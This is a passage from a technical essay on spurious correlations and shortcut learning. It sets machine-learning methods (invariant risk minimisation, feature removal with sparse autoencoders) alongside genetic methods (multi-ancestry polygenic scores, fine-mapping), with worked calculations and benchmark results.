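Changing the network instead of the data avoids having to construct ties. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that many corrections require developers to name the spurious attribute in advance. Their method splits a model's activations into two parts, one that predicts human preferences and one from which a second network should be unable to predict them. They report less sensitivity to length and flattery, and better results on maths and dialogue tasks. But the preference labels guide the split, so a shortcut that predicts those labels could still end up in the part the model uses.

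### Choosing between accuracy before and after a shift

The hotel model lost no accuracy on familiar comparisons because it could predict the preferences about as well without the spurious attributes. But if a skin-lesion classifier needs the ink marks to reach its highest accuracy, any method that stops it from using them will lower its accuracy on photographs from the same clinics. Family-based scores currently lose accuracy in the population they were trained on because their weights are noisier and because they no longer benefit from the confounding.

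How much accuracy to give up on familiar cases depends on how often the correlation will break. Suppose model A is 95% accurate on familiar cases and 60% accurate on shifted ones, while model B is 90% and 80% accurate. B is 5 points less accurate on familiar cases and 20 points more accurate on shifted ones, so it makes fewer errors overall if more than 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%, of future cases are shifted. If an error on a shifted case does twice as much harm as one on a familiar case, the threshold falls to 5 / (5 + 40), or about 11%. When nobody can estimate the share of shifted cases, choosing the model with the higher worst-group accuracy is a cautious option, provided the smallest group has enough test cases to measure its accuracy.

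Developers don't always need one model for everyone. A clinic could use a standard score for patients who resemble the GWAS sample and a family-based score for others, if tests in each group support that choice. The choice also depends on what the score is for. A score that partly reflects the environment can still help predict who will fall ill in the population where researchers trained it. It is much less useful for predicting which of two siblings will fall ill, because siblings largely share that environment.

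## Training on several populations or data sources

Someone balancing a dataset must know which correlation to break. Data from several places may already contain the necessary variation, because the link between ancestry and diet, or between a scanner and a disease, can be strong in one place and weak in another. Geneticists combine GWAS from several populations mainly to improve prediction in groups with little data. Machine-learning researchers have more often used several sources to identify and discard shortcuts.

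### How a multi-ancestry score works

*Improving Polygenic Prediction in Ancestrally Diverse Populations* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced PRS-CSx, which builds a score from several GWAS in four steps.

1. Take the results of a separate GWAS for each population, along with a reference sample that shows how variants correlate in that population.

2. Set a prior for each variant, meaning a range of effects that are plausible before looking at the estimate. For variant j in population k, the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance ψⱼ × σₖ² / Nₖ. Here Nₖ is the size of the GWAS and σₖ² is the trait variance that the variants don't explain. The model estimates ψⱼ from all the GWAS together, and it has the same value in every population.

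3. Estimate each variant's effect separately in each population. For a variant that is uncorrelated with its neighbours,

 adjusted effect = GWAS estimate × ψⱼ / (1 + ψⱼ)

4. Give each person one score per population and combine them:

 final score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

 A regression in a sample from the target group sets the weights w, and other people from that group serve as the test.

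Suppose a small African GWAS gives a noisy estimate of 0.02 for some variant. If ψ is 0.1, the model keeps 9% of the estimate, or about 0.002. If a large European GWAS shows a clear association at the same variant, ψ might rise to 9, and the model would keep 90%, or 0.018. The model therefore shares information across populations about which variants matter, but the size and even the direction of an effect can differ between them.

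A simpler approach is to average the GWAS results and build one score from the average. Ruan and colleagues advise against this when the populations differ, because the averaged results mix several patterns of linkage disequilibrium and the method assumes effects are the same in every population.

### How much accuracy improves

Ruan and colleagues tested PRS-CSx on 33 traits, using GWAS from UK Biobank and a Japanese biobank. Compared with a similar score based on UK Biobank alone, the median gain in R² was 5.2% in people with European ancestries, 32.9% in those with East Asian ancestries and 16.9% in those with African ancestries. For 14 of the traits, they could add a third study, mostly of African American and Hispanic or Latino participants. That study had fewer than 50,000 people for each trait, but including it raised the median R² in the African group by a further 28.1%.

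*Leveraging global genetics resources to enhance polygenic prediction across ancestrally diverse populations* (Pain, 2025) compared many methods on ten traits. Median GWAS sample sizes were about 297,000 people for the European population, 147,000 for the Japanese and 13,000 for the Ugandan. With LDpred2, combining scores from two populations raised the correlation between score and trait by 21.8% in the African target group and 14.0% in the East Asian one, relative to a score from one population. Squaring the correlations turns these into gains of roughly 48% and 30% in R².

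The shared prior seems to contribute little to these gains. Pain found that PRS-CSx did no better on average than fitting a score to each GWAS separately and combining them, which is step 4 without the shared prior. Ruan and colleagues had found that the shared prior improved R² by 7% to 8%, but that is only about 4% in correlation. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (Oselu, Isewon and colleagues, 2026) describes a later benchmark, PGS-hub, in which combining separately fitted LDpred2 scores beat PRS-CSx. Most of the benefit apparently comes from having a second GWAS and tuning the combination in the target group.

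A large gap in accuracy remains. Oselu and colleagues cite studies in which scores trained on Europeans lost about 80% of their accuracy in people with African ancestries. A 48% gain would raise such a score from about 20% of its accuracy in Europeans to only about 30%. The gap can be smaller when the second GWAS is larger or the populations are more alike. In *Shared genetic architectures of educational attainment in East Asian and European populations*, a PRS-CSx score for years of schooling explained up to 4.0% of the variation in East Asian samples and 6.1% in a European one.

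Higher accuracy in a new group doesn't show that a score has stopped relying on spurious features. A variant with a false association in the European GWAS can still get a high ψ, because the prior doesn't require effects to agree across populations. The weights in step 4 apply to whole scores, so they can reduce the influence of the European score but can't separate its causal variants from its confounded ones. Oselu and colleagues also warn that a gain from a larger combined sample is easy to mistake for a gain from better modelling.

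### Why pooling can cancel confounding

Averaging GWAS results across cohorts can reduce confounding if the confounding differs between them. Suppose an allele has a direct effect of 0.01. In one country it is more common where incomes are high, which adds 0.02 to its estimated effect, and in another it is more common where incomes are low, which subtracts 0.02. The estimates are 0.03 and −0.01, and their average is 0.01. Recruiting more people in the first country would have made its estimate more precise but left it near 0.03.

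Tan and colleagues found signs of this in their family study. For education, the correlation between direct and population effects averaged 0.547 within individual cohorts and rose to 0.689 when they pooled the cohorts. Both figures are corrected for sampling error, so the larger sample alone doesn't explain the increase. Tan and colleagues suggest that confounding varies somewhat randomly across cohorts and partly cancels when they are pooled. They saw similar patterns for other traits.

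A rough calculation shows how complete the cancellation was. If each population effect is a multiple of the direct effect plus an unrelated bias, then

correlation = 1 / √(1 + B)

where B is the variance of the bias divided by the variance of the part due to direct effects. A correlation of 0.547 means that B = 1/0.547² − 1 = 2.34. Averaging ten equally large cohorts with independent biases would cut B to a tenth of that, 0.234, and raise the correlation to 1/√1.234, or about 0.90. The observed 0.689 corresponds to a B of 1.11, so pooling removed about half of the bias variance instead of nine-tenths. Some of the bias was probably common to many cohorts.

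The calculation simplifies by treating all cohorts as equally biased and assuming that direct effects are the same in each. The real analysis had 16 cohorts of unequal size, and biases would cancel less if a few large cohorts dominated. But even if one cohort had half of the total weight and nine others shared the rest equally, independent biases would give a correlation of about 0.78. The within-cohort figure has a standard error of 0.052. Moving it two standard errors in either direction changes the prediction for ten equal cohorts to between 0.84 and 0.94, still well above 0.689.

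Shared bias is plausible because neighbouring countries can have similar gradients in ancestry and living conditions, and parents in each may influence their children's schooling in similar ways. Combining 79 studies also did not remove the north-south bias from GIANT's height results.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Pooling helps most when a spurious correlation changes direction between sources, because a correlation with the same direction everywhere remains in the pooled data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed using differences in the correlation's strength instead. In their example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% do in another. A network trained on all the pictures would learn to associate grass with cows, but the difference between 80% and 90% is evidence that the association is unstable.

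Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, divides a network into a part Φ that computes features and a final classifier w. Its objective is

minimise over Φ and w: R₁(w ∘ Φ) + R₂(w ∘ Φ) + …

subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every source

Rₑ is the average loss in source e, and w ∘ Φ means applying w to the features from Φ. Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the condition. The condition excludes features such as grass, because the best weight for grass differs between the two countries.

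Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a second training problem inside the first, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ × [slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1]² }

In this version, Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a number that multiplies it. If a slightly larger or smaller w would lower the loss in some source, the slope of that source's loss with respect to w isn't zero, and training adds a penalty. The setting λ controls the size of the penalty.

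They illustrate the idea with two inputs. Input A influences the outcome Y, and Y influences input B:

A = noise with variance σ²

Y = A + noise with variance σ²

B = Y + noise with variance 1

The value of σ² is 10 in one source and 20 in the other. The table shows the best regression coefficients in each source.

| Inputs used | Source with σ² = 10 | Source with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 |
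| B only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| A and B | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the coefficient for predicting Y from A alone is the same in both sources. Ordinary training would still rely mostly on B, because B predicts Y much more accurately in these sources. The best single rule based on B multiplies it by 0.968, and its mean squared errors in the two sources add up to 1.9, compared with 30 for A. But in a new source with σ² = 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.94 for the rule based on B and 0.10 for the rule based on A.

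The penalty reverses the preference for B only if λ is large. For the rule based on B, the slope is 0.62 in the first source and −0.62 in the second, so the squared slopes sum to 0.78. The rule based on A has no penalty, so its total loss is lower only if λ exceeds (30 − 1.9) / 0.78, or about 36. A developer who chose λ by accuracy on the familiar sources would pick a much smaller value and get a result close to that of ordinary training.

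Arjovsky and colleagues use the same example to criticise several alternatives. Minimising the loss in the worst source amounts to reweighting the sources, so the model still relies on B when B is useful in all of them. Methods that give features similar distributions across sources would reject A, because its variance doubles from one source to the other. Invariant causal prediction, an older method, looks for a set of inputs whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every source. It fails here because the noise in Y changes between sources. The number of possible sets also doubles with each added input, reaching about a million with 20.

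### The early benchmarks

Arjovsky and colleagues also designed a test with coloured digits. The label depends on the digit but is wrong for a quarter of the images, so a model that ignores colour can be at most 75% accurate. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images from one training source and 90% from the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) summarises later benchmarks, whose results were discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains on coloured digits disappeared when researchers couldn't use the test source to choose settings. None of the methods they tested consistently beat ordinary training by a significant margin on seven image datasets. A second benchmark, WILDS, used real data such as satellite images and tissue slides. IRM and a method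 that aligns activations across sources didn't improve on ordinary training for any of the seven WILDS datasets, and both were more than 10% less accurate at detecting tumours.

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with seven alternatives on medical data. They trained networks on two American collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a collection from outside the United States. None of the alternatives did better than ordinary training. Across eight diagnoses, the average AUC was 0.862 with ordinary training and 0.857 with IRM. A network trained on X-rays from the test collection reached 0.894, so there was room for improvement.

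They also predicted deaths in intensive care, using a shortcut they could control. They added an artificial input that copied the correct answer with a different error rate in each of three training regions. The table gives the AUC in the test region, where the input was wrong 90% of the time.

| Error rate of the added input in the three training regions | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of the seven alternatives |
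|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 |

Without the added input, ordinary training reached 0.879. In the last row, the input was slightly helpful in one region, useless in the second and slightly misleading in the third. Pooling the regions nearly cancelled these effects, so ordinary training was almost unaffected. In the first row, the input was helpful in every region. The differences between regions were as large as in the last row, but no method used them well enough to do better than guessing.

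The choice of validation data mattered more than the method. When Zhang and colleagues chose settings using a region where the added input was wrong half the time, the AUC in the first row rose to 0.678 for ordinary training and 0.733 for IRM. In another experiment, increasing the differences between training regions improved most methods, including ordinary training.

A more realistic shortcut was no easier to remove. The team dropped patients from the data so that men died far more often than women in the training regions and less often in the test region. Ordinary training had an AUC of 0.766 and the best alternative had 0.782, a difference that could be due to chance. When the networks were also given each patient's gender, the AUC of ordinary training fell to 0.652, and none of the alternatives did noticeably better.

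### Newer results and the role of pretraining

The benchmarks may partly explain these disappointing results. Many of them, as noted earlier, probably don't penalise a model for relying on a shortcut, so removing the shortcut improves scores little. When Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the shortcuts in their 2026 text experiments, favouring stable features clearly beat ordinary training. But they had built those shortcuts to vary between sources, so the result shows only that such methods can work under favourable conditions, which ordinary datasets may not provide.

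Other methods try to work without labelled sources. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes an extension of IRM called ZIN, which uses additional information about each example to learn how to divide the data into sources while it learns stable features. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting the data at random does not help, because the resulting sources have the same correlations, and that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations.

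Large pretraining datasets also combine many sources, but training usually ignores which source an example came from, so pretraining should act more like pooling than like IRM. It should weaken shortcuts whose correlations differ in direction between sources and keep those that most sources share. Ravuru and Srivastava's finding that RoBERTa relied on fewer text shortcuts than the less extensively pretrained BERT fits this expectation, but the two models also differ in other ways.

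Varied pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning a new shortcut later. Zhang and colleagues' X-ray networks started from weights trained on a large and varied set of photographs but still lost accuracy at the new hospital. The language model that made unnecessary web searches had also been pretrained extensively, and it learned to make them from only 1,000 further training questions.

### What must differ and what must stay the same

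All of these methods work only if the spurious link differs between sources while the causal link stays the same. For pooling, the spurious link must differ in direction, or at least be absent from many sources. IRM can in principle use a difference in strength alone, but the intensive-care results show that this is hard in practice.

The second half of the condition can fail too. If an allele raises blood pressure only where people eat a lot of salt, a method that keeps only variants with the same effect everywhere would discard a causal variant. PRS-CSx avoids this by allowing effects to differ, so it can't use a difference as a sign of confounding. Hu and colleagues found that average effects are nearly the same in people of European and African ancestry in Britain, which suggests that real differences may often be small there. In anti-causal tasks, a change in how common the label is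 can also make a reliable feature look unstable, as in the rash example.

The number of sources also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds features that are stable in all sources if the relations are linear and there are enough training sources that differ sufficiently from one another. With 100 inputs and features that span 50 dimensions, the theorem requires more than 52 sources. Two or three were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

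Both fields often discard the information these methods need. Machine-learning researchers routinely shuffle examples from different sources together before splitting them into training and test sets. Many genetic consortia publish only results averaged across populations, and Ruan and colleagues urge them to release results for each ancestry group.

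## Locating the causal features

Comparing GWAS results across ancestry groups can also help identify causal variants. Two neighbouring variants may be almost perfectly correlated in one population but only weakly correlated in another, where it is easier to see which one affects the trait. A score that weights the causal variant instead of a correlated tag should keep more of its accuracy in other populations.

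### Statistical fine-mapping

A single causal variant can make hundreds or thousands of its neighbours look associated with a trait, as Wang and Huang (2022) explain in *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases*. By chance, a non-causal variant can have the strongest association. Statistical fine-mapping estimates the probability that each variant in a region is causal.

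The simplest version assumes that exactly one variant in the region affects the trait. For each variant, researchers calculate a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit if that variant is the cause than if none is. A common approximation, which *Genome-wide association and epidemiological analyses reveal common genetic origins* applies to two gynaecological conditions, can be written as

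Λ = √[V / (V + ω)] × exp{(z² / 2) × ω / (V + ω)}

probability that variant j is the cause = Λⱼ / (sum of Λ over all variants in the region)

Here z is the test statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error), V is the squared standard error, and ω is the variance of the effects that researchers consider plausible beforehand. In a large study V is tiny compared with ω. If two variants have the same V, the odds in favour of A over B are then roughly

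odds = exp[(z_A² − z_B²) / 2]

Suppose the test statistics are 6 for A and 5.7 for B. Both pass the usual GWAS threshold. The odds that A rather than B is the cause are exp[(36 − 32.49) / 2], or about 6 to 1, which gives A a probability of 85% and B 15%.

In a second population, where the two variants are weakly correlated, the statistics are 4 and 1.2. The odds there are exp[(16 − 1.44) / 2], or about 1,450 to 1. If the same variant is responsible in both populations, the two sets of odds multiply to about 8,400 to 1. Most of this evidence comes from the second population, although neither variant would pass the GWAS threshold there.

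The correlations between A and B explain why. If A is the only cause, B's expected statistic is A's multiplied by their correlation, so correlations of 0.95 in the first population and 0.3 in the second would give the observed 5.7 and 1.2. If B were the cause, A's statistic in the second population should be about 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, but it is 4. Reaching the same odds in the first population alone would take about five times as many people. Correlations can differ even more in practice. *Multi-ancestry meta-analysis of keloids uncovers novel susceptibility loci in diverse populations*, a study of raised scars, reports two variants with an r² of 0.48 in European populations and 0.003 in African ones.

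### When the probabilities mislead

The assumption of a single causal variant can fail. Wang and Huang simulated two causal variants, each with an effect of 10, and a third variant that had no effect but was correlated with both. In a GWAS-style regression, the third variant had the largest estimated effect, at 7.8, compared with 5.8 and 5.3 for the causal variants.

Testing every combination of causes quickly becomes impossible, because 50 variants have more than a quadrillion combinations. A widely used method called SuSiE instead assumes that a few variants each contribute one effect. It estimates each effect in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

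The calculation also assumes that the causal variant is on the list. If it is missing, the variants that tag it share the probability. Fine-mapping also doesn't remove population stratification, because it looks for the variant that best explains an association and doesn't test whether ancestry produced the association. In the chopsticks study, it could assign a high probability to a marker only because the marker's frequency differed between the two groups of students.

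Chen, Paschou and Gao (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking of multi-ancestry fine-mapping under variant heterogeneity and LD mismatch*, tested nine fine-mapping methods on simulated GWAS of 300,000 people from each of two ancestry groups. They compared the sizes of credible sets, the smallest sets of variants that should contain a causal variant with 95% probability. Three related methods that analysed the groups jointly had median set sizes of 25 to 32 variants, compared with 49 when each group was fine-mapped separately and the results were then combined.

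Even the joint methods often couldn't identify individual variants. At a false discovery rate of 5%, one of them found 23% of the causal variants shared by the groups, compared with 12% for separate analyses. Two other methods merged the GWAS results before fine-mapping and performed much worse, with credible sets that contained a causal variant only 62% and 29% of the time. Merging obscures the differences in linkage disequilibrium that make a second population useful.

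Adding a population can also worsen fine-mapping if a variant's effect differs there. *Combining functional annotation and multi-trait fine-mapping methods improves fine-mapping resolution* gives this as the likely reason multi-ancestry analysis does worse than single-ancestry analysis in some regions. Joint methods also usually consider only variants present in every population, so they can miss a causal variant found in just one.

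### Using the probabilities as weights

A score can benefit from fine-mapping even when the causal variant is uncertain. Suppose A is the cause, and A and B vary equally. A score could split the weight between them evenly or in proportion to their probabilities of being causal, 85% and 15%. The table shows the share of A's contribution to the trait that each score captures.

| Weights on A and B | First population (correlation 0.95) | Second population (correlation 0.3) | Relative accuracy |
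|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% and 50% | 98% | 65% | 67% |
| 85% and 15% | 99.8% | 98% | 98% |

The three scores are about equally accurate in the first population, but their accuracy differs greatly in the second. Held-out accuracy in the first population therefore gives little reason to prefer the weights that transfer best.

PolyPred, which Weissbrod, Kanai and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea across the genome. It combines fine-mapping with functional annotations, which describe what is known about each position, such as whether a change there alters a protein. The method has four steps.

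1. Estimate how much each kind of annotation contributes to the trait's heritability.
2. Use those estimates to set each variant's probability of being causal before looking at its own association.
3. Fine-map each region and weight each variant by its average effect across the possible explanations.
4. Combine the resulting score with a standard one, using a small sample from the target population to decide how much each should count.

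The standard score in step 4 helps because fine-mapping can miss many weak effects. Weissbrod and colleagues reported gains in accuracy over a standard score alone, ranging from 7% in people with South Asian ancestries to 32% in those with African ancestries.

*Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SBayesRC, a method that estimates the importance of annotations and the effects of variants together. It assumes that each variant either has no effect or has an effect drawn from one of four bell curves of increasing width. A variant's annotations change the probabilities of these five options, so they can affect both how likely the variant is to have an effect and how large that effect is likely to be.

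Zheng and colleagues trained scores on Europeans in UK Biobank, using about 7 million SNPs and 96 annotations. They compared the results with SBayesR, an earlier method that used about 1 million SNPs and no annotations.

| Ancestry of the test sample | Average gain in R² |
|---|---|
| European | 14.2% |
| South Asian | 16.0% |
| East Asian | 22.6% |
| African | 33.7% |

Part of each gain is a general improvement that also helps Europeans. Dividing by the European gain suggests that relative accuracy rose by about 2% in the South Asian group, 7% in the East Asian group and 17% in the African group. These figures are rough because the European average covers 28 traits and the others cover 17. The largest of these improvements would raise a relative accuracy of 20% to only about 23%.

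SBayesRC was also 15.4% more accurate than a version of PolyPred, on average across the three non-European groups. In people with East Asian ancestries, SBayesRC with European data alone did nearly as well as PRS-CSx with European and Japanese data. Combining SBayesRC scores from both populations roughly doubled its gain.

The annotations helped most when the data included more variants. In Europeans, adding only SNPs raised R² by 2.8% and adding only annotations raised it by 3.2%, but adding both raised it by 14.2%. According to Zheng and colleagues, this is because an annotation describes the causal variant. If that variant is missing from the data, a tag carries its signal but may have a different annotation. For example, a causal variant might alter a protein while its tag lies in DNA with no known function, so the method would wrongly treat the tag as likely to have little effect.

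### Removing features from a network

Human judgments about what a network's features respond to can serve a purpose similar to that of annotations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such judgments to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any training examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. They had trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

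The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues' method, called SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Use sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as sums of features.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy: effect of a feature = loss with the feature set to zero − loss with it unchanged. Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so they approximated these effects from the slope of the loss.
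3. Have a person inspect the important features, by reading texts that activate each one and seeing which words it makes more likely.
4. Set the features that the person judges irrelevant to zero, and optionally train the classifier further on the original data.

The search found 67 important features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of those 55 promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% would mean no reliance on gender.

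| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features eliminated most of the reliance on gender, and further training on the biased biographies brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. Reweighting or balancing the groups was impossible because the training set contained no female professors or male nurses. SHIFT also doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted attribute in advance, as erasing a single direction does.

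However, the method relies on a person to judge which features are spurious. Most people know that gender doesn't determine whether someone is a nurse, but it may be much harder to judge an unfamiliar pattern in a medical scan. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, so a shortcut could remain in the part they missed, which nobody could inspect.

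### Later dictionaries and an unreliable benchmark

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general-purpose autoencoders with specialised ones and reported a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on the same task, up from 76.0%. But it chose which features to remove using balanced biographies labelled with gender, and SHIFT was designed to work without such data. The 76.0% matches the result Marks and colleagues got from human judgement, so better features may not explain the whole improvement.

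Researchers also turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal. It trains a biased classifier, removes the features most associated with the unwanted attribute, and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) each introduce a new way of training autoencoders and report better or comparable scores on the benchmark.

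Those scores are weak evidence of progress. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that when the benchmark removed 500 features, its scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer. With the usual setting of 10, scores still fell for two of four autoencoders. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features to measure each autoencoder's quality directly. When the benchmark removed many features, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. In a comparison of four similar designs, the winner was different for each of three random seeds. These are problems with the benchmark, so they don't refute SHIFT's original result, but they make it hard to tell which later methods improve on it.

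*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when autoencoders were trained on artificial data with known features, positively correlated features leaked into each other's dictionary entries, while uncorrelated features did not. A shortcut is by definition correlated with the label, so its entry may also contain some of the useful signal. Removing the entry would then remove that signal too, much as dropping a tag can remove the signal of its causal neighbour.

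### Reading neurons and translating activations

Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. More recent work suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. Cammarata goes further in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

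Neurons have an advantage over dictionary entries because they are part of the model, so they don't change when someone trains a new autoencoder. But removing a shortcut could still require changing many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Another approach translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implied them, which could alert researchers to a shortcut they hadn't thought of. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so researchers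 still need to check the descriptions. A description that mentions gender also doesn't show that gender affected the answer.

Some leading interpretability teams no longer treat a full explanation of a network as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully but now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety within 18 months. Removing a known shortcut doesn't require a full explanation of the network, though showing that no other shortcut remains comes much closer to requiring one.

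### Two causal questions

Researchers use fine-mapping to find which input causes the outcome in the world, and interventions on a network to find which feature causes the model's output. The two can differ, as the bird classifier illustrates.

| | The model uses it | The model does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable evidence of the species** | Bill shape, in a good classifier | Bill shape, in a classifier that looks only at the background |
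| **Unreliable evidence of the species** | Water behind the bird | A photographer's watermark that the classifier ignores |

Interventions can't show that water is unreliable evidence. Similarly, fine-mapping can suggest that a variant affects a trait, but it can't show whether a particular network uses that variant.

Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020), in *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, show that the SNPs a network relies on can differ from those that affect the trait. They trained networks on simulated data with 10,000 SNPs, of which 10 affected the trait, then ranked the SNPs by their contribution to each network's predictions and treated the top 10 as causal. On average, only 64% to 70% of the causal SNPs made the list. Two networks that differed only in their random seed fitted new data about equally well but relied on different SNPs, so the rankings could accurately describe both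 networks and still misidentify the causal SNPs.

Fine-mapping a network's features wouldn't connect the two questions either. In Zech and colleagues' combined X-rays, the hospital alone predicted pneumonia better than the network did within either hospital, so fine-mapping could assign a high probability to a feature that identifies the hospital. To show that a network relies on a spurious feature, researchers need evidence about the world, evidence about the network, and a reliable link between them. For the metal token on an X-ray, this would involve four steps.

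1. Establish whether the token should predict pneumonia elsewhere. Knowledge of how technicians place it may be enough, and X-rays from other hospitals can provide a check. Because this is an anti-causal task, the question is whether the disease reliably produces the pattern.

2. Find an internal feature that responds to the token. Adding the token to an X-ray should change the feature's activation, while changing the lungs should not. Otherwise, removing the feature could also remove evidence of disease.

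3. Change the feature's activation and measure the effect on the prediction, preferably at several strengths, because other parts of the network may compensate. If the prediction doesn't change, the network may recognise the token without using it.

4. Remove the feature and test the network on X-rays where the token points to the wrong answer. An improvement there, with little loss on X-rays without a token, would support both the judgement about the world and the choice of feature.

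Geneticists find steps 2 and 3 easier because they know a score's inputs and weights, but step 1 is much harder for them. Wang and Huang note that researchers can now edit single DNA letters in living cells, but not yet across the whole genome, and that laboratory tests don't fully reproduce what happens in a person. Fine-mapping narrows the list of variants worth testing. Someone who finds an unfamiliar but influential feature in a medical network has a similar problem, because they can't tell by inspecting the network further whether the feature reflects a new sign of disease or practices at one hospital.
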